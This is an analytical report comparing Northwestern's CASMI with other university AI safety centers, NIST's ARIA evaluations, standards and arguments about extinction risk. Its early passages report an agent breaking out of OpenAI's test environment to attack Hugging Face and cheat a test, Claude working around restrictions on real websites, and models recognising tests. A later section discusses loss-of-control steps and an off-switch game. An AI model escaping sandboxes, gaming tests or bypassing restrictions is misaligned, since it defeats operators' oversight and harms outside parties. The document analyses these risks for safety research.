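The same California paper called frontier risks "speculative and remote" for the moment, although possibly existential. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio and published in February, found that current systems lacked the abilities they would need to escape human control for good, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Models also distinguished tests from real use more often than before, which makes good behavior in tests less reassuring. The experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

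Two incidents later in the year made part of the question less speculative. In July, according to Fortune (2026), an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of OpenAI's closed test environment. It reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on the test. Some people dismissed this as a marketing stunt, while others saw it as a sign that advanced AI could threaten humanity.

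Then in October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company's model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

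According to a skeptical article from the University of Sydney, the model in the Hugging Face attack learned nothing from the break-in and was identical afterwards. In the article's account, such systems can't rewrite themselves as they work and have only the goals that people give them. This usefully corrects talk of machines waking up, but an agent can do damage without goals of its own. It can take a goal from a person, such as a high score on a test, and pursue it by means that the person would have forbidden.

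The 2026 incidents clearly show systems acting against their operators' wishes. Loss of control also means that operators can't readily stop such a system, and the incidents are much weaker evidence of that, since Anthropic could still remove Claude's internet access. Extinction would require far more, because a system would have to keep resisting attempts to shut it down and gain enough power to kill everyone.

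Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason for calm in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing a capability from getting institutions to adopt it, and argue that adoption is slow where safety is critical. Slow adoption gives hospitals and power companies time to notice problems, but it offers less protection against an agent that breaks out of a laboratory, because the agent can attack without anyone adopting it.

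Hammond's grounds for doubt have not held up well. In July 2024 he told The New York Times that chatbots struggled with math "because they were never designed to do it," and a year later he said they "aren't reasoning." In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day after the models found the proof, it had been formalized in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. If "reasoning" means getting from premises to a correct conclusion that nobody had reached before, such models can do it, though one can still say that they work by predicting text.

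The proofs remove one reason for dismissing extinction risk, the claim that these systems only imitate thought and so could never outwit anyone. They also show that relying on "not today" is risky, because the systems' limits can disappear within a year. They don't show that a model will seek power or escape its operators. A model can try thousands of approaches to a proof without consequences, and a mathematician can check the result exactly. But taking control of a society would involve unpredictable people, physical equipment and mistakes that others would notice.

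### Can a method built on past harm detect an unprecedented one?

The white paper ranks harms by their severity and scale. The same multiplication can put extinction at the top of the list even if it is very unlikely. Suppose that AI systems already in use cause 10,000 deaths a year, and that AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people in any given year. Both numbers are invented. The expected number of deaths from extinction, meaning the average over many imagined years, is:

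1/100,000 × 8 billion = 80,000 deaths a year

That is eight times as many deaths as the present harm causes. At a probability of 1 in 800,000, both come to 10,000 deaths, and below that the present harm is worse. At 1 in a million, for example, extinction accounts for 8,000 expected deaths. The calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and many people who prioritize existential risk would count them.

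The choice between projects depends on how much good the work would do as well as on how bad the harm is. A program that prevented a tenth of the present deaths would save 1,000 lives a year, while one that cut the 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction by 1 percent would save 800 in expectation. Someone who accepts that chance could therefore still choose the first program.

CASMI's approach can't provide a probability of extinction, because it relies on past cases and there are none. The world's survival so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the yearly chance of extinction were one in two, the world would survive the four years since ChatGPT's release about 6 percent of the time. Four years of survival certainly can't distinguish a probability of zero from 1 in 100,000, and future models will differ from the ones released in that time.

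The other side's probabilities are also judgments, not measurements, and an argument that works for any probability, however small, could justify unlimited spending on any imagined disaster. Safety engineers partly avoid this problem by breaking a disaster into steps. They can use the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup power to estimate the chance of a kind of reactor meltdown that has never happened. For loss of control of an AI system, the steps might include the system working around restrictions, operators failing to notice, and the system being able to survive attempts to shut it down. Researchers have some evidence about the early steps and almost none about the last.

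CASMI's methods could help with those early steps. The AI Incident Database, which the center supports, accepts reports of near harms as well as harms, so a break-out from a test environment could go into it even if nobody was hurt. In 2022, CASMI researchers also announced DANGER, a framework that generates stress tests for safety-critical systems. The center's approach allows it to study such warning signs in frontier models, although its published projects have focused on other topics.

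Concerns about present harms and existential risk may meet more directly in the idea of accumulative risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes this from decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. In accumulative risk, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption reinforce one another and gradually weaken a society's institutions, until a shock that the society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

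The white paper describes societal harm in similar terms, as "death by a thousand cuts." Hammond has similar worries. In a 2024 interview with Northwestern Now, the university's news site, he said that people who accept a phone's suggested replies are "ceding control" a little at a time. He also feared that separate news feeds would make it harder for people to find common ground and cooperate. He said this was not necessarily a crisis in itself, and he didn't connect it with extinction. To make that connection, CASMI would have to study how harms interact, because Kasirzadeh's argument depends on one harm making a society less able to recover from the next, while the white paper adds up many small harms.

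## How CASMI compares with other university AI safety centers

CASMI's model comes from product safety. Its sponsor pays for research at several universities, and the results are meant to become tests and practices that many developers can share.

### The UL mark as a model for AI

Einarsson and colleagues suggest in CASMI's white paper that audits of AI systems could work like product testing by Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL became the accepted judge of whether an electronic product was safe, although it isn't a regulator and can't stop anyone from using an unsafe one. Manufacturers seek its mark because customers want to see it. An AI developer could similarly submit a system to auditors and then show customers that it was "free from known harms." Einarsson and colleagues add that nobody would then have to worry about liability. That is optimistic, since a safety mark on a heater doesn't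 prevent a lawsuit after a fire.

UL Research Institutes paid for both the white paper and the workshop behind it, which may help explain the choice of example. CASMI doesn't appear to have set up its own certification scheme.

The analogy also leaves out some of the pressure behind the UL mark. American workplace-safety rules, for instance, require many kinds of electrical equipment to be approved by a recognized testing laboratory. An AI mark would need buyers who insist on it, and the federal government could be one. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, agreed with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop consistent ways to test AI systems before agencies use them, according to Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools* (2026).

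### CASMI's work with NIST

NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. CASMI helped NIST look for ways to apply the part of the guide called Measure, which deals with assessing risks.

On 16 and 17 October 2023, CASMI held a workshop in Washington with the Federation of American Scientists and the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), a research institute that NIST and the National Science Foundation support. The announced goal was a testbed, a controlled setting for studying how AI systems perform and affect society. In Northwestern Engineering's *Workshop to Explore Sociotechnical Standards to Better Manage AI Risks* (2023), Hammond said researchers needed to "go beyond articulating harm to measuring harm."

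TRAILS's *Operationalizing the Measure Function of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists four problems that the participants worked on in separate groups. One group discussed how to turn qualitative findings, such as interviews, into scores. The others worked on experimental protocols, running a testbed, and documentation that other evaluators could reuse. TRAILS said the work would help NIST test real systems with many human subjects.

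Seven months later, NIST announced a program much like that, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Hammond welcomed it in a commentary titled "The New Dawn of AI Evaluation." ARIA tests an application at three levels. Scripted prompts check whether it does what its developer claims, red teamers try to make it misbehave, and ordinary people use it for everyday tasks.

NIST didn't want to test chatbots with dangerous information, so it used harmless substitutes. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that has to discuss a television series without revealing later episodes. The spoilers stand in for information about things like dangerous biological materials. This makes the test safe and easy to repeat, but a chatbot that reveals spoilers might still refuse to help with a pathogen, because developers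 train models specifically to refuse such requests.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The results give some support to CASMI's view that evaluators must study people along with the software. One television chatbot scored 3.55 out of 10 for risk when red teamers attacked it and 4.29 when people used it normally, according to NIST's full report (2025). The difference came from the users' own questionnaires, since trained annotators rated the two kinds of session about equally. The annotators' task was also hard. In their uncalibrated judgments of whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times.

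NIST's ARIA program doesn't offer anything like a UL mark. The program overview, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, rules out using the tests for certification or oversight. Participants in the pilot could not advertise that they had taken part. NIST also leaves others to decide what score is good enough (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024, *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*). In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, which may help auditors who want to set their own passing scores.

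CASMI's contribution to this work is hard to find. Neither the pilot report nor the design document, which has 66 references, cites the center's work, though the design document does cite earlier research by Abigail Jacobs, who helped lead the 2023 workshop. The workshop may have influenced ARIA through conversations, or NIST may already have been planning the program. CASMI's news page lists no standard or audit that used the center's output, and none has turned up in NIST's ARIA documents.

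CASMI has also tried to reach decision-makers directly. In early 2024, Hammond briefed members of two Illinois House committees and the Chicagoland Chamber of Commerce, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Engaging with Lawmakers, Business Leaders to Promote AI Safety* (2024).

### Four other centers

The table compares CASMI with TRAILS and three other centers: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon, and the Stanford Center for AI Safety.

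| Center | Founded | Main funders | What it means by safety | Main output | Place of extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASMI | 2022 | UL Research Institutes | Finding and preventing harms from AI systems | Grants, workshops, evaluation frameworks | Absent from its white paper |
| CHAI | 2016 | Open Philanthropy and other private donors | AI that benefits people and stays under their control | Alignment theory | Loss of control is its founding concern |
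| FOCAL | 2022 | Cooperative AI Foundation, Polaris Ventures, Jaan Tallinn | Cooperation among advanced AI agents | Game theory | Part of the motivation for its funders |
| Stanford | By 2019 | Member companies | Well-founded confidence in how a system behaves | Methods for proving and testing behavior | Not its main subject |
| TRAILS | 2023 | NSF and NIST | Trustworthy AI that reflects the needs of those it affects | Research with affected communities, measurement methods | Not its main subject |

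CHAI, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, studies how people can stay in charge of machines more capable than they are, which it calls a problem of control. It proposes building machines that try to satisfy human preferences but remain uncertain what those preferences are. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to watch people, ask them questions, and let them correct it. CHAI (2022) calls the mathematical version an assistance game.

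Suppose a digital assistant is about to book a nonrefundable hotel room. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its user would like the hotel, a result worth 10 points, and a 40 percent chance that the user would hate it, which would cost 10 points. The assistant can book at once, switch itself off, or show the user the plan and let the user switch it off. If the user judges correctly, the expected results are:

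- Book at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Let the user decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The assistant does best by letting the user switch it off. But the advantage disappears if the assistant is certain that the user would like the hotel, because booking at once and waiting are then both worth 10 points. The advantage also shrinks if the user makes mistakes. If the user judges wrongly 40 percent of the time, waiting is worth only 2 points, the same as booking at once. The idea therefore depends on keeping the machine uncertain in the right way and on people judging its proposals reasonably well.

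FOCAL, directed by Vincent Conitzer, studies how AI agents interact. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Software agents, unlike people, may be able to read each other's code. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, which removes the incentive to cheat because a program altered to cheat would no longer be a copy. Two agents might each pass a safety test alone and still do serious damage in a conflict with each other, a risk that a UL-style test of single products would miss.

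The Stanford center is closer to traditional engineering. Several researchers who later led it helped develop Reluplex, a 2017 method for proving facts about a neural network, and tried it on networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Unlike an ordinary test, which tries only some situations, a proof covers every situation within a stated range. However, the engineer has to say exactly what the network should do, which is possible for "turn right if another aircraft is close on the left" but much harder for "don't mislead the patient."

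TRAILS, which the University of Maryland leads with George Washington University and other partners, is the center most like CASMI. Both take a sociotechnical approach, and both worked on the same part of NIST's framework. TRAILS puts more weight on involving the people an AI system affects, and holds that there can be no trust or accountability unless they take part in creating it.

The amount of money doesn't explain why the centers chose such different problems. CHAI received more than $17.1 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in roughly its first six years, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. That funding and UL's pledge to CASMI each come to between $2 million and $3 million a year.

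The funders' interests match the differences better. CHAI began with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, which listed it under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, 2016). CASMI's sponsor became known for testing products, and TRAILS gets some of its funding from the agency whose framework it helps to develop. But funders also choose researchers who already share their interests, so the ideas may have come before the money. Russell was warning about the control of advanced AI before the grant.

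CHAI has built a research group and a community of affiliates around one theory, and planned to invite about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). CASMI spread its grants over many fields. That structure suits a center looking for many kinds of harm, but it produces less of a shared body of work that can continue when the grants end.

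### Can standards cover frontier models?

A UL-style test works well for a product with a known use and a history of failures. Engineers know how toasters start fires, can test for those faults, and can expect other toasters of the same model to behave like the one they tested. A tool that detects one eye disease is similar, as long as the hospital uses it as intended and the developer retests it after any change.

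Frontier models fit this pattern badly. They have many uses and change often, so a certificate may soon describe a version that nobody uses. A promise that a model is "free from known harms" is also weakest where the worst harm would be a new one. And some models can recognize when they are being tested. *Role of Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, describes the lack of agreed standards as a barrier to evaluating AI, perhaps most of all for the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks.

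The UL mark's biggest gap is models that only their developer uses, because the mark depends on customers and these models have none. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing and internal use, so a mark required only before sale could have come too late to prevent them.

Standards can cover how a developer works as well as what it sells. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how organizations manage AI, and INCITS/NIST's *AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System Crosswalk* (2023) advertised a workshop on using the standard together with NIST's framework. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define unacceptable levels of risk, evaluate their most advanced models against them, and report serious incidents. The chapter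 covers loss of control as well as weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, goes further on internal use by requiring the largest frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company.

These rules answer much of the objection about internal models and frequent updates, since a procedure can apply to every new version before anyone uses it. But they give weaker assurance than a product test, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedure even if the procedure set the acceptable risk too high. Auditors can also disagree about what a standard requires, so *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023), from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, recommends that independent bodies accredit auditors.

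Standards can address catastrophic risks as well as present harms. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) covers catastrophic risk and was written to accompany the NIST framework that CASMI later worked on. Dan Hendrycks was leading the Center for AI Safety when it later issued the extinction statement. By March 2026, NIST was coordinating tests of AI for cyber, chemical and biological risks with other federal agencies (NIST, 2026). CASMI could have applied its interest in measurement to such risks without giving up the UL model.

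### Research that crosses the divide

Some academic work already treats the two sets of problems together. In February 2025, researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania for a workshop on the science of safe AI. Some came from an NSF program on systems that learn, such as robots and self-driving cars, and others studied AI safety more broadly. Open Philanthropy, CHAI's founding funder, had helped pay for the NSF program.

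In the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), Rajeev Alur and his colleagues observe that safety is easier to define for a robot than for a chatbot or a system that recommends treatments to doctors, where what counts as safe depends on the context. CASMI had reached much the same view when it decided to study one profession at a time. But the report also calls for theory and tools that give guarantees about how a system will behave, a goal closer to the Stanford center's work and to CHAI's search for provably beneficial AI.

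ARIA has also drawn on alignment research. In the design document, Schwartz and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on training AI with feedback from people who disagree with one another. Conitzer of FOCAL and Russell of CHAI are among its co-authors. A chatbot that advises patients already has to deal with such disagreements, as would a far more capable system.
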